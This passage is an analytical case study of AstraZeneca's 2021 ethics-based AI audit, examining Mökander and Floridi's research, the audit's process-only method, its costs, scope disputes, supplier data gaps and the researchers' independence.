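# The AstraZeneca case study of ethics-based AI auditing

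## What ethics-based auditing promised, and how AstraZeneca prepared for it (2020–2021)

In the last quarter of 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca had an outside professional services firm audit how well AstraZeneca followed its own ethics principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Jakob Mökander, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Luciano Floridi, a professor of philosophy there, followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months. Researchers cite their paper, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), because it is one of the few published accounts of a large company going through such an audit.

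### What the term covers

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured process that checks an entity's past or present behaviour against moral principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department, a procedure or a piece of software. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) had worked out the theory the year before in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. Floridi co-wrote that paper, so he and Mökander had argued for the method in print before they studied AstraZeneca.

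The wording "ethics-based" is deliberate, because an "ethical audit" could mean an audit carried out ethically. In ethics-based auditing (EBA), ethics provides the standard, much as accounting rules do in a financial audit. The auditor asks what an organisation ought to do beyond what regulations already require. EBA also goes further than publishing a code of conduct, because someone has to show that the organisation keeps to the code. That person or group must be outside the normal chain of command, and can be a contractor, a government body or a separate unit within the firm.

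EBA does not determine which principles are right. An organisation may adopt a public set, such as the OECD's, or write its own. This makes the method flexible, but it also lets a company choose the standards it is audited against. The 2021 paper acknowledges this, stating that EBA leads to good outcomes only in combination with justifiable values and sincere intentions.

In an ethics-based process audit, the auditor judges an organisation's procedures, roles and documents. In a technical audit, the auditor inspects an AI system's code or data, or tests its outputs on many different inputs. For a model that helps choose patients for a clinical trial, a process auditor might ask whether the team has a rule for checking its data for missing groups, who is responsible for the check and where it is recorded. A technical auditor might run the model on patients from different groups and compare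 the errors. A team could do well in the process audit even if its model failed the technical one. AstraZeneca's audit was a process audit throughout.

Mökander and Floridi also distinguished an audit's feasibility from its effectiveness. An audit is feasible if an organisation can carry it out at acceptable cost, and effective if it improves the conduct of the firm or of its AI systems. Evidence of feasibility is much easier to get, since a researcher only needs to watch one audit run to completion. Showing effectiveness requires some measure of conduct before and after the audit, and ideally a comparison with firms that had no audit.

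### The case for such audits in 2021

By then, more than 75 organisations had published guidelines on ethical AI, most of which shared five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, acting justly and being able to explain the system. Developers had much less help in applying them. The 2021 paper by Mökander and colleagues cites interviews in which software developers called ethics important in principle but remote from their daily problems. Vague principles can also make it easier for a firm to pick the ones that suit what it already does, or to make ethical claims it cannot support.

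The argument for audits rests on two ideas. The first is that regular procedure and transparency improve governance. A person making a decision can weigh a hard case when it comes up, but an automated system applies the norms its designers built into it. The moral choice is therefore made at the design stage, where outsiders rarely see it. If a firm takes every system through the same steps and records who decided what, an investigator can trace a harmful output back to a choice and the person responsible for it.

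The other idea is that early attention to design prevents harm. A team that must explain its data and its purpose before launch may notice a problem while it is still cheap to fix. Mökander and Floridi repeat an estimate from software engineering that a bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in design. That estimate is for ordinary software faults and may not hold for unfairness. The argument has better support in the 2021 paper's observation that most serious failures of automated systems stem from flawed requirements, which debugging does not catch, rather than from coding errors.

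From these ideas the 2021 authors drew six benefits. They argued that EBA could:

- inform executives and legislators about what a system is doing and which values it embodies;
- raise public trust, and with it the use of worthwhile technology;
- let organisations follow local norms and laws;
- reduce suffering by anticipating harm;
- ease conflicts of interest, for example by letting an authorised auditor see trade secrets that the public cannot;
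- make clear who is accountable for what.

They called these advantages "potential and far from being guaranteed". They illustrated them with existing tools and frameworks but did not measure any of them in a company.

The authors attached demanding conditions to these benefits. They wanted audits to treat the AI system as part of its social setting, leave a traceable record, link misconduct to sanctions, and fit the firm's strategy and incentives. They also wanted auditors and system owners to work together continuously and use what they learned to redesign the system. A sound procedure, in their view, should combine an examination of the reasons behind a system's decisions with a review of its code and a study of its effects on people. They admitted that no organisation was likely to meet all these conditions at once. AstraZeneca's audit was a single exercise with no technical component,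 much narrower than the authors' design, so its results are only partly relevant to their theory.

### Limits that the authors had already conceded

Much of the 2021 paper is about the limits of EBA, some of which are conceptual. The authors counted more than six definitions of fairness in the literature, some of them incompatible, so an auditor who calls a system "fair" has chosen one disputed definition over others. An audit can reveal such trade-offs, but someone else has to decide how to resolve them.

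Other obstacles are technical. Complex models are hard to interpret, and teams that revise their software every few weeks keep changing the system the auditor has to assess. Laboratory tests give only limited information about a system that adapts to its surroundings once in use.

Incentives are another problem. Audits cost money, which burdens small firms most, and the audited party may cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust readings during emissions tests. A firm also knows far more about its own systems than any auditor does, and can use that advantage to argue for weaker standards.

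The authors' most relevant concession for AstraZeneca was that there was no clear institutional structure for who audits whom. They thought that internal audits and audits by professional service firms both raised doubts about objectivity, and that ethics-based auditing would only be as good as the institution behind it. They preferred to have a regulator authorise independent agencies to do the auditing. Like any company acting voluntarily in 2021, AstraZeneca had no such agency available, and it hired a professional services firm.

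### How little evidence there was

Despite this, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC had all developed services to check clients' AI, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had drafted guidance on auditing it. Research lagged behind, and Mökander and Floridi noted earlier arguments that audits *can* help organisations check their engineering or verify claims about their systems, italicising "can" themselves.

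Mökander and Floridi named three earlier case studies. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had examined bias in commercial facial recognition in 2018, a team led by Vidur Mahajan had described a way to audit AI used in radiology, and Emre Kazim and colleagues had audited recruitment algorithms. These studies dealt with particular kinds of AI system. Almost nothing was known about how a large organisation goes through an audit or what gets in the way, and Mökander and Floridi set out to fill this gap.

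### AstraZeneca and its principles

AstraZeneca, headquartered in Cambridge, England, develops and sells prescription medicines. In 2020 it had 76,100 employees and revenue of $26.6 billion, according to its *Annual Report and Form 20-F Information 2020*. Early in the pandemic, the company agreed to develop and supply the University of Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine.

AstraZeneca was already using AI in several parts of its business. Researchers used knowledge graphs, which are databases of the relationships between things such as genes, diseases and compounds, to find new drug leads and design better trials. Image recognition software helped staff analyse medical scans, and the company reported that it cut the time this took by more than 30%. Language-processing software sorted adverse event reports, which describe harm to patients after taking a medicine, so that staff could deal with the most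 serious ones first. A sorting error could delay the response to a dangerous side effect.

In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published the Principles for Ethical Data and AI (the "ethics principles"). There are five, and they require the company's use of data and AI to be:

- private and secure;
- explainable and transparent;
- fair;
- accountable;
- human-centric and socially beneficial.

Each heading includes more concrete statements. Under fairness, the company says that it will "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". Under transparency, it promises to document its algorithms appropriately and to make decisions explainable. Some of these statements are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can check whether documentation exists, but has very little to check in the promise to respect human dignity, which comes under the last principle.

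The company took more than six months to write the principles, so the work began in the spring of 2020 or earlier. Its sustainability team led the drafting, with internal workshops and advice from outside experts. AstraZeneca's *Sustainability Report 2020* says one concern behind the effort was that algorithms might reproduce human biases about race and gender, and describes the company as the first in its industry to share such a framework publicly. The company had not yet settled how to apply the principles. In the same report, Margi Sheth, who led the project, said she hoped they would bring confidence "as we learn together how to apply them in practice".

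Mökander and Floridi record that, besides its ethical motives, AstraZeneca expected AI governance to strengthen its brand, get more value out of its AI projects and prepare it for coming laws. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, midway between the publication of the principles and the audit.

### One set of principles, many structures

AstraZeneca let each business area build its own AI governance structure, provided it was consistent with the company's published principles. It chose this approach because the areas ran independently and differed in their aims, their ways of working and how far they had adopted digital technology.

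AstraZeneca had good reasons not to impose a uniform system from the top. A drug company already has long-standing procedures for data, quality and product safety, and Mökander and Floridi argue that staff tend to ignore new rules that duplicate old ones. A uniform system would also have conflicted with how the whole company was organised. As a result, AstraZeneca had a common standard but no common procedures for meeting it, which later complicated the auditors' work.

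To hold the local efforts together, the company took four measures that applied everywhere.

The compliance document broke each principle down into statements that staff could act on. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper whose authors include three AstraZeneca employees, describes the aim as more "tangible and actionable" formulations. Transparency, for example, required every business area to be open about where it used AI and about the strengths and limits of its systems. An auditor can check this without examining a model's internals, so this reading suited a process audit. AstraZeneca's *Sustainability Report 2021* also mentions a Responsible AI Standard Operating Procedure, which the company published in October 2021, as the quarter of the audit began. This may be the compliance document under a formal name,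 or a separate text.

**The Responsible AI Playbook** gave more detailed guidance on developing, testing and deploying AI systems. This online repository, which the company keeps updating, directs employees to relevant resources and summarises the regulations that apply to different uses of AI. The research and development division's data office built it, but anyone in the company can use it.

AstraZeneca created two new bodies, an AI resolution board and a Responsible AI Consultancy Service. The board reviews uses of AI that the company classes as high-risk. The consultancy service gives ethical guidance, helps teams put the principles into practice and monitors the governance of AI projects. Combining advice with monitoring is awkward because the service ends up checking work it helped to shape.

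**The audit** was the only one of the four to bring in an outsider, as Mökander and Floridi point out. An external auditor usually sees less of a company's inner workings than its staff do, but is also less likely to miss a serious flaw because of shared assumptions. The firm's name is not public because the researchers signed a non-disclosure agreement.

About four full-time staff led and coordinated this work during 2020 and 2021, in addition to the time managers and project teams put in. AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the audit itself, and the findings were meant for decision-makers inside the company.

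## The audit of late 2021 and how it was observed

The audit had two parts. In a company-wide governance audit, the external auditor looked at how AstraZeneca organised and managed its use of AI. In a series of in-depth reviews, it looked at selected projects, some developing AI systems and others only using them. In both parts, the auditor asked whether the company's procedures were sound and complete, and how far different units followed them.

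### How the audit worked

AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the whole audit process. Employees first held internal meetings to prepare. In the audit meetings, the external auditor's staff questioned employees and reviewed documents the employees had provided. Employees then met again to evaluate the results. All these meetings were online because AstraZeneca's staff work in many countries and Covid-19 still restricted travel.

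The external auditor aimed to find out how far each business area had adopted the ethics principles. Its method varied by area because each had built its own governance structure. The business areas themselves selected the projects for the in-depth reviews.

Mökander and Floridi class this as an audit that a company uses to manage its own risks. The results went to decision-makers inside AstraZeneca, so the audit did not directly serve a regulator checking whether a system meets legal standards, or a customer or investor who might want an audit before dealing with the company. Mökander and Floridi describe how the audit worked but do not report the external auditor's conclusions or recommendations, so readers cannot tell how well AstraZeneca did.

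The auditors gathered evidence by interviewing key decision-makers and reviewing a sample of documents. Mökander and Floridi describe this as an assessment based on "management representation", meaning the auditors worked mainly from the company's own account of itself.

They could have used a checklist of yes/no questions. Checklists have some merit, since they turn ad hoc habits into regular steps and strengthen the hand of employees who raise concerns. They can also reduce an audit to box-ticking, as earlier researchers had warned. The auditors chose open-ended questions instead, so that managers and developers could explain how and why they had built a system. They asked, for example:

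- whether the company had rules on when and how to use AI;
- what evidence would show that a system was fair or robust;
- how a team had collected, cleaned and processed its data.

One of the auditors told the researchers that the richest information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions". According to Mökander and Floridi, the most productive moments came when AstraZeneca's experts and the auditors discussed how to measure a particular model's properties, and so had to question what they meant by fairness or transparency.

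Asking open questions is a good way to make people think about their work, but a weaker way to verify it. An auditor who asks how a team cleaned its data can judge whether the answer is coherent and consistent with the documents, but cannot tell whether it is true without looking at the data. Open answers are also harder to compare between business areas or years than the results of a fixed checklist.

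### The dispute over technical tests

The external auditor did not examine any source code, data sets or model outputs in detail, which surprised some interviewees. One employee (P14) complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and whether the documentation was complete, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi reply that previous research supports the procedure well. They cite one work for the claim that people can always understand a technology through its design and intended goals, and another for the claim that outside auditors can reach verifiable conclusions without seeing a system's data or model. Neither work is about interviews, and one supports the audit more than the other.

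In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argued that no computer system is wholly beyond understanding, because somebody chose its purpose and judged it fit for use. He said reviewers can scrutinise design documents even when they cannot follow the finished software, and advised them to be sceptical of any poorly documented development process whose products significantly affect people. On this view, P14 was wrong to think that complete documentation had nothing to do with AI.

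Kroll described two ways of understanding a system: through its design and goals, and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Mökander and Floridi mention only the design and goals. Kroll also wanted developers to test their systems and assumptions in the real world. He gave the example of a lending model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothing may well correlate with income, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and he thought a critical evaluation should reject such a model. Interviews would uncover the fault only if somebody on the team already knew about it. Kroll's paper therefore supports reviewing documents as one part of an audit, but not as a substitute for testing.

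The other work is a poor fit. Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2019), in *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems*, studied film recommendations on IMDb, Google Play and Netflix's DVD rental site. They had no access to the companies' algorithms or user data. Over about two weeks, their software recorded the recommendations on the pages of more than 170,000 films on IMDb and smaller numbers on the other two sites. They then simulated 1,100 users who followed the recommendations to varying degrees, and measured which genres each user saw. Google Play's recommendations separated users by genre the most, and IMDb's the least.

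Dash and colleagues reached conclusions about these systems from public information, as Mökander and Floridi say, but they did so by testing outputs, which AstraZeneca's external auditor did not do. Since they did this testing without seeing any code, their work is a better argument for adding output tests to such an audit than for leaving them out.

Mökander and Floridi also make two practical arguments for process audits. One is that they require less access to confidential code and data, which makes them easier to arrange. This matters most when an auditor has to work against a company's wishes, but AstraZeneca commissioned its own audit and could have shown its systems to the external auditor in confidence. Mökander and Floridi's 2021 paper had listed this kind of privileged access as a benefit of ethics-based auditing.

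The other argument for a process audit is that the auditor and the company work together to improve the procedures that will shape future systems, instead of judging past systems and assigning blame. This argument is stronger, because a single flawed procedure can affect every system a team builds. But this collaboration also makes the auditor partly an adviser, and so less independent of the company than an inspector would be.

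Mökander and Floridi concede that a process audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but is "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects over time of self-learning systems in complex surroundings. The limit also applies to models that never change after launch. Such a model may make more errors for one group of patients than for another, and interviews will not reveal this unless someone has measured it. Mökander and Floridi regard process and technical audits as complementary, so their disagreement with P14 is mainly about whether a process audit is worth doing on its own.

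### What the audit cost

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to about 3.6 people working 40 hours a week. Mökander and Floridi date it to a single quarter, which is slightly shorter than 14 weeks. They call the audit "relatively light-touch", and technical tests would have taken more hours.

Mökander and Floridi do not specify who worked the 2,000 hours. In the companion paper written with AstraZeneca staff, Mökander and colleagues attribute all of them to AstraZeneca's employees and say the company also paid the external auditor. Neither paper gives the fee, so the total cost is unknown. The hours also exclude what Mökander and Floridi call variable costs, which arise when a company acts on an audit's recommendations, for example by adding steps to its development process or having people oversee a system continuously.

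The audit probably took up a small part of the time AstraZeneca spent on AI governance. About four full-time staff coordinated that work in 2020 and 2021. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, they put in about 14,400 hours, seven times the figure for the audit. The companion paper counts these staff only from the publication of the ethics principles in November 2020. On that basis, the total to the end of 2021 would be about 8,000 hours, still four times the audit figure. A company that started without such governance would have to do much of this work before an auditor had anything to assess.

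Both papers cite, alongside these figures, an estimate made for the European Commission that put the average cost of certifying an AI system under the proposed AI Act at €16,800 to €23,000, or roughly 10–14% of the system's development cost. Mökander and Floridi use it to illustrate how hard such costs are to estimate precisely, and note that critics thought it too low. The companion paper uses a rounded figure of €20,000 as a comparison for AstraZeneca's spending.

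The two figures are only loosely comparable. The European figure is a forecast, in euros, of the cost of certifying one system against legal requirements. AstraZeneca's is a record of the hours spent on a company-wide audit against voluntary principles and on reviews of an unstated number of projects. To compare them, a reader would need to know the external auditor's fee, the cost of an employee's hour and the number of projects.

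Mökander and Floridi nevertheless conclude that businesses have clear incentives to adopt effective audits, because problems are cheaper to fix early. Their evidence is the estimate that the same software bug costs 15 times as much to fix late as early. A company cannot infer from this whether an ethics audit will find any faults, or find them early enough to save money.

AstraZeneca's audit would have paid for itself in this way only if catching faults early had saved more than the fee and the cost of 2,000 hours of staff time. Mökander and Floridi report no such faults or savings. Some of the projects in the in-depth reviews were already using AI systems, so they had probably passed the design stage, when faults are cheap to fix. The audit may still have been worth the money for other reasons, such as preparing for new laws, but the 15-fold figure is not evidence of that either.

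### How the researchers studied the audit

Mökander and Floridi carried out a longitudinal case study, which means that they followed one organisation over time. They had three research questions:

- How do firms integrate ethics-based auditing with their existing governance structures?
- What challenges do they face when they try to implement it?
- What are the best practices for preparing and conducting such an audit?

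None of these asks whether the audit improved AstraZeneca's AI systems, and the authors state that they did not try to measure this.

In his doctoral thesis (2023), Mökander describes the fieldwork more fully and presents it as his own, with Floridi as his supervisor. The fieldwork ran from November 2020, when AstraZeneca published the ethics principles, to December 2021. He joined weekly meetings of the research and development division's data office, the team that had built the Responsible AI Playbook, and had access to its online working folders. He attended internal meetings as well as audit meetings, so he could hear how employees discussed the audit among themselves.

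He also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some of them more than once. He added interviewees through referrals rather than fixing a list at the start, and tried to balance their roles, genders, ethnicities and educational backgrounds. His interview guide has 33 questions, which are separate from those the external auditor asked. He wanted to know, for example, how people would define an AI system, who in their team was accountable for decisions about AI, and what constraints they had met during the audit. Because the interviews took place alongside the meetings, he could ask about points that had come up in them.

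Mökander took notes instead of recording the interviews, to put people at ease. As a result, nobody can check the study's quotations against a recording. Finding interviewees by referral also tends to lead to people who know each other, so a researcher who starts with those running an audit may hear less from employees who ignored it.

Mökander gave recurring topics in the notes short labels, or codes, and grouped the resulting 76 codes by subject into 26 sub-themes and then nine themes. These became the nine lessons that he and Floridi published. This is a standard method for interview data, but it relies on judgement, and Mökander does not mention a second person coding the same notes to see whether they would arrive at similar themes.

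A non-disclosure agreement with the external auditor allowed Mökander into the audit meetings. The Oxford Internet Institute's research ethics committee approved the study. He told participants who he was and why he was there, and he stored no personal details. These terms probably made people more willing to talk. They also prevent outsiders from checking the account, because readers do not know which firm did the audit, which projects it reviewed or who the interviewees were.

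### Funding and independence

AstraZeneca was already funding Mökander's doctorate at Oxford through a studentship, and he used that agreement to propose the case study to the company. He writes in his thesis that AstraZeneca was receptive because senior staff wanted to know whether ethics-based auditing could help them apply their new principles, and because the company had a communications interest in being associated with research on responsible AI.

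He and Floridi had also held long discussions with a German car company that was planning an ethics-based audit. That company intended to do the audit internally, and the researchers had no established relationship with it that would guarantee access. So the funding helped determine which company they studied.

Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to produce findings their sponsor wants to hear. They took several precautions. The university administered and paid the studentship, so no money passed directly from AstraZeneca to Mökander. He told the company that he was an independent researcher and that his work would be critical as well as constructive. He and Floridi also compared what employees told them with other sources.

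These steps are sensible, and the authors disclose the funding. Their paper also includes material unflattering to AstraZeneca, such as P14's complaint. But Mökander still depended on the company for both his income and his data, and no administrative arrangement could change that.

It is also unclear how far he was only an observer. Mökander and Floridi write that they "observed and analysed" AstraZeneca's activities. In the companion paper, Mökander, Floridi and three employees from AstraZeneca's data office write that they "helped guide and coordinate" the roll-out of AI governance over 12 months, and the abstract refers to first-hand experience of "shaping and driving" it.

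Two footnotes in the companion paper largely reconcile these descriptions. In one, the authors credit the three employees with shaping, coordinating and driving the work, and in the other they write that Mökander and Floridi "observed and documented" it from the third quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2022. The "we" in the main text therefore seems to cover people with different roles. Even so, Mökander had been observing the data office, and members of that team became his co-authors within a year of the audit.

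Mökander writes in his thesis that neither he nor AstraZeneca's staff found it easy to separate his role as a researcher from his role as an expert on hand. Managers and developers often asked for his advice, including on which systems the audit should cover and which measures it should use. He avoided giving his opinion but directed them to sources on the options. He also kept a list of questions for joint research after the case study ended.

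Pointing people to particular sources can still influence what they decide, especially when they are designing something for the first time. Nothing in the three accounts suggests that Mökander did any of the auditing himself. He was an observer who had some influence on the preparations he described, and he probably saw the data office's difficulties more clearly than those in other parts of the company because he was close to that office.

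## What made the audit difficult: scope, uneven standards, suppliers and measurement

Most of the difficulties that Mökander and Floridi recorded at AstraZeneca were ordinary problems of running a large company, which they expected to be familiar to management scholars. Few came from the inner workings of AI models. AstraZeneca had to decide which systems its rules covered and get independent business areas to follow one standard. It also depended on suppliers whose data it could not see, and it had no agreed way to measure success.

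### Which systems counted as AI

AstraZeneca struggled to settle the material scope of its ethics principles, meaning the set of systems and processes to which they apply. Internal audit staff warned that a narrow definition of AI would let some risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians in the IT and research departments worried that a broad definition would add layers of governance to well-established methods. One manager (P5) said the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using statistical techniques that had long been standard in the industry.

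P5's view might have conflicted with European law. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in the European Commission's draft AI Act of 2021, which counted "statistical approaches" as AI if they produced outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Under that wording, a team could have been running AI systems without thinking of its work as AI.

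Both sides had something to gain from their own definition. Mökander and Floridi observe that a governance initiative can expand the mandate and budget of the units that run it, and a manager whose project falls outside the scope has less paperwork. The disagreement was also about patients. AstraZeneca trains AI systems to detect how patients respond to treatment and to link their reactions to the safety risks of particular drugs. Leaving such a system ungoverned could harm people, and so could delaying it with unnecessary reviews. Mökander and Floridi therefore think a drug company often cannot simply "err on the safe side".

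According to the companion paper by Mökander and colleagues, AstraZeneca spent "countless meetings" on the question of scope. They argue that a company setting a scope has to trade off precision, ease of use and generality. A rule covering only neural networks, for example, would be precise and fairly easy to apply, but would miss risky systems built in other ways. If the rule instead covered anything that raises an ethical concern, it would miss little, but every team would have to guess what it meant.

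AstraZeneca stopped looking for a precise definition. Instead, its Responsible AI Playbook lists the capabilities that bring a system within scope, such as emulating cognitive tasks, and gives examples of each. A t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain, is out of scope when an analyst runs it during data analysis. But an automated statistical test is in scope if it informs decisions that affect people, such as which arm of a clinical trial a patient joins. Scope depends on how the company uses the result, even though the mathematics might be much the same in both cases.

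Systems within scope then receive a low, medium or high risk rating, which determines how much governance they need. The rating depends on the risks a system poses to people and to the company, and on how far it makes decisions without human judgement.

Mökander and colleagues name these methods in their classification paper. A "Switch" sorts systems into AI and not AI, a "Ladder" ranks them by risk, and a "Matrix" classifies them on several dimensions, such as context, data and type of model. AstraZeneca in effect used a loose Switch followed by a Ladder, as the draft AI Act did. This combination is easier to apply than a Matrix, and a ranking by risk does not go out of date whenever the technology changes. However, someone has to assess each system's risk at the start, often a manager with a stake in the result.

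### The missing inventory and the choice of projects

The Playbook helped teams decide whether the ethics principles applied to their own projects, but it did not provide a complete inventory of the AI systems that AstraZeneca built, bought or used. A list of examples cannot settle every case, and the company's "high-level" definition of AI allowed each business area to refine the scope for itself, according to a footnote in Mökander and Floridi's preprint. Two areas could therefore classify the same tool differently, so adding up their lists would not have produced a reliable total.

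Without an inventory, the external auditor relied on the business areas to choose the projects for the in-depth reviews. This limits what anyone can infer from the reviews.

Suppose a company has 200 AI systems, 20 of them badly governed, and an auditor has time to review ten. If the auditor picks the ten at random from a complete list, the chance of missing all 20 badly governed systems is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191, or about 34%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 66%. Reviewing 20 systems instead would raise that chance to about 89%.

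Now suppose the business picks the ten. If managers put forward their best-run projects, the auditor may find no bad systems, however careful the reviews. This can happen even if managers do not intend to hide anything. If they choose at random from the 100 systems they readily think of as AI, and only five of the 20 bad systems are among those 100, the chance of finding at least one bad system falls to about 42%.

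Mökander and Floridi do not describe how AstraZeneca's business areas chose projects for review. Managers may have offered their riskiest projects, which would have made the reviews more probing than reviews of a random sample. But the external auditor had no full list of projects to check the selection against, so the reviews could reveal problems in the chosen projects but not how common such problems were elsewhere.

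There are also reasons to expect managers to select favourable projects for an audit. Mökander and colleagues write in the classification paper that executives under pressure to cut costs may not want staff to raise red flags too often. They add that managers and developers may prefer to handle a risk quietly, because reporting it could end the project or bring more oversight. This passage is about how organisations in general rate their own risks and gives no example from AstraZeneca, but the same incentives would apply to a manager deciding which project to show an auditor.

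Mökander and Floridi conclude that any ethics-based audit will struggle to produce verifiable claims until the whole organisation accepts the scope. That may be too strict, because an auditor can verify a claim about one project even if the company hasn't agreed on what else the audit should cover. Claims about the company as a whole do need an agreed scope and some form of inventory. To start an inventory before settling every hard case, a company could ask teams to register doubtful systems as well as obvious ones.

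### Divisions with different ideas of risk

The business areas also worked differently. Mökander and Floridi contrast research and development (R&D) with Commercial, which sells the company's medicines. R&D staff routinely build AI systems, so understanding the underlying statistics is close to their core work, and a central data office manages their data. Sales representatives in Commercial mostly use analytics software as a means to an end, and analytics there is largely decentralised.

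The two divisions also meant different things by "risk". Many people in R&D work directly with patients or patient data, and they thought mainly of harm to patients. Some thought of privacy above all. One interviewee (P2) often had to remind colleagues with a long background in data protection that AI ethics involved more than obeying privacy law. Employees in Commercial typically understood risk in financial or contractual terms.

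Mökander and Floridi regard both views as valid, but the difference is a problem for a company that sets its level of governance by risk. For example, a program might suggest which doctors a sales representative should visit. A commercial manager might rate it low-risk because little money depends on any one visit. Someone from R&D might rate it higher out of concern that doctors in poorer areas would be the last to hear about a new treatment. The amount of scrutiny the program received would then depend on who rated it.

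To deal with this, Mökander and Floridi recommended in a May 2022 paper that compliance assurance be harmonised across business areas and risk assurance be adapted to each area's understanding of risk. In compliance assurance, an assessor checks a system or procedure against existing laws and regulations. In risk assurance, the assessor asks open-ended questions about how a system works or how a unit finds and manages risk.

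The companion paper of November 2022, which Mökander and Floridi wrote with three AstraZeneca employees, gives different advice. Mökander and colleagues argue that regulations vary so much between countries and sectors that auditing a whole multinational for compliance with the same substantive standards is not always feasible. They now say it is "both possible and desirable" to run harmonised *risk* audits in every part of the company, because their open questions leave local managers room to justify their choices.

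Neither paper explains the change, which may be partly a matter of wording. Another footnote in Mökander and Floridi's preprint states that the AstraZeneca audit had the same control objective in every business area, while the method of verification varied. A risk audit could therefore have a harmonised objective but use questions specific to each area, in which case the two papers agree about risk.

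The two papers' advice on compliance is harder to reconcile. The earlier paper may be recommending a common procedure, such as requiring each area to list the laws that apply to a system and show that it meets them. That could work in any country, whereas the later paper questions whether a company can apply the same substantive rules everywhere. The new co-authors may also help explain the difference, since they had spent months rolling out AI governance in a company that operates under many legal systems and were well placed to see where uniform checks would fail.

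Neither version directly addresses the ethics principles, which are not laws. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, defines compliance assurance more broadly, as a comparison with any existing set of standards. By that definition, AstraZeneca could treat its own compliance document as the standard and ask every business area for the same evidence, such as a record of each system's known limitations. National differences in law would not hinder that part of an audit.

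CDEI also notes that the open-ended methods of risk assurance suit the context but need a lot of judgement, and that people can misunderstand one another if they have different risks in mind. This was already a problem between R&D and Commercial. If an auditor lets each division define risk its own way, the results may be fair to both, but the board may still not know which division needs more attention.

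AstraZeneca has since given its AI governance more central leadership. In *Frontier Challenges in Enterprise AI Governance*, Patel (2026) describes himself as the company's head of enterprise AI governance, responsible for its global approach to governance, compliance and risk management.

### What suppliers would not show

AstraZeneca builds some of its AI with partners and buys some finished systems from vendors. In 2019 it began working with BenevolentAI, a British start-up, to study chronic kidney disease using AstraZeneca's data and BenevolentAI's knowledge graph. In 2021 it started a project with GRAIL, an American company that develops tests to detect cancer early.

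The company's promise to use inclusive datasets was hard to audit for systems from outside vendors, because neither the staff nor the external auditor could fully see the training data or the vendor's internal procedures. A team that had trained its own model could answer the auditor's questions about its data. P14, the employee who had complained that the audit had little to do with AI, could not answer the auditor's question about one vendor system: "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success."

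Mökander and Floridi fear that this gap could give managers a reason to outsource risky projects, which would face an ethics review if staff built them in-house but not if the company bought them from outside. Floridi calls this "ethics dumping", the export of unethical activities to countries or organisations with weaker rules. He and Mökander report no case of it at AstraZeneca. A manager with no wish to evade the principles might still buy a product because it would arrive sooner than one that had to pass an internal review, and the effect on oversight would be the same.

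The proposed remedy is to apply the same requirements to every AI system, whatever its origin, and to enforce them through procurement. The company would add ethical criteria where its existing purchasing process has gaps, instead of creating a separate layer of review, and would write those criteria into contracts with research partners. The drug industry has accepted in principle that requirements should apply whatever a system's origin. The *AI Ethics Principles* (2022) of IFPMA, its international trade association, cover both AI that companies develop in-house and AI from third parties. According to the OECD's profile of Oliver Patel, AstraZeneca's governance framework now covers AI that the company develops, procures or uses.

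How well this works depends on the contract. If the vendor merely promises that its data are inclusive, the buyer still has to take its word for it. A right to inspect documents about the data is more useful, but a large vendor may refuse it, and contracts signed earlier may not include it. The buyer can also run the product on its own test cases and compare the errors for different groups of patients, which requires no access to training data. AstraZeneca's audit included no such tests, so it could not make up for missing information this way.

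AstraZeneca still relies on outside models. Its chief data officer, Brian Dummann, said in an interview for CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca’s AI Strategy* (2025) that the company gives staff a range of commercial and open-source models and does not intend to get all its AI from one partner. Each additional supplier may have training data that an auditor cannot see.

### Staff who did not know the rules

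AstraZeneca took over six months to write its ethics principles and another year to embed them. Even so, Mökander and Floridi found that "pockets of the organisation" were still unaware of the compliance document while the audit was under way. They do not say how large these pockets were or which business areas they were in.

The document's date may partly explain the lack of awareness. If it was the Responsible AI Standard Operating Procedure of October 2021, some employees had only a few weeks to find out about it. The lack of awareness is more worrying if the document was an older text.

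Mökander and Floridi attribute the problem to limited attention, since employees receive a constant stream of messages about governance initiatives. They recommend that senior executives support the communication, and that it explain how the rules apply to employees' daily work and why existing procedures are not enough. The companion paper adds that employees need incentives to follow the rules and a way to raise concerns without fear of blame. This advice is plausible, but it is based on what the researchers saw and heard in one company, and they did not compare different ways of communicating.

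The audit itself seems to have helped. Managers talked to their teams about the ethics principles because they knew an auditor was coming, and business areas had a reason to develop procedures they could show. But several interviewees thought the preparations took up too much attention. P2 felt the need to remind the team that they were doing the work because it was right, not because of the audit.

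This makes the audit's evidence harder to interpret. A team that tidied its documents in September would look well organised in November, and the auditor could not easily tell whether the habit would last. A second, unannounced check some months later would have helped show whether it did. Mökander and Floridi followed the case only to the end of 2021.

Awareness of the rules matters even more if employees have more discretion. Dummann told CDO Magazine that AstraZeneca was combining its separate privacy, security and AI reviews into a single assessment and leaving more first-line decisions to employees. The single assessment should reduce the duplication that puts people off, but leaving more decisions to employees makes it more likely that someone who does not know the rules will be applying them.

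### How to tell whether it worked

A company that spends money on AI governance will want evidence of improvement. One approach is to measure properties of its AI systems, such as fairness. Mökander and Floridi cite a list of more than 20 fairness metrics, but some of them conflict.

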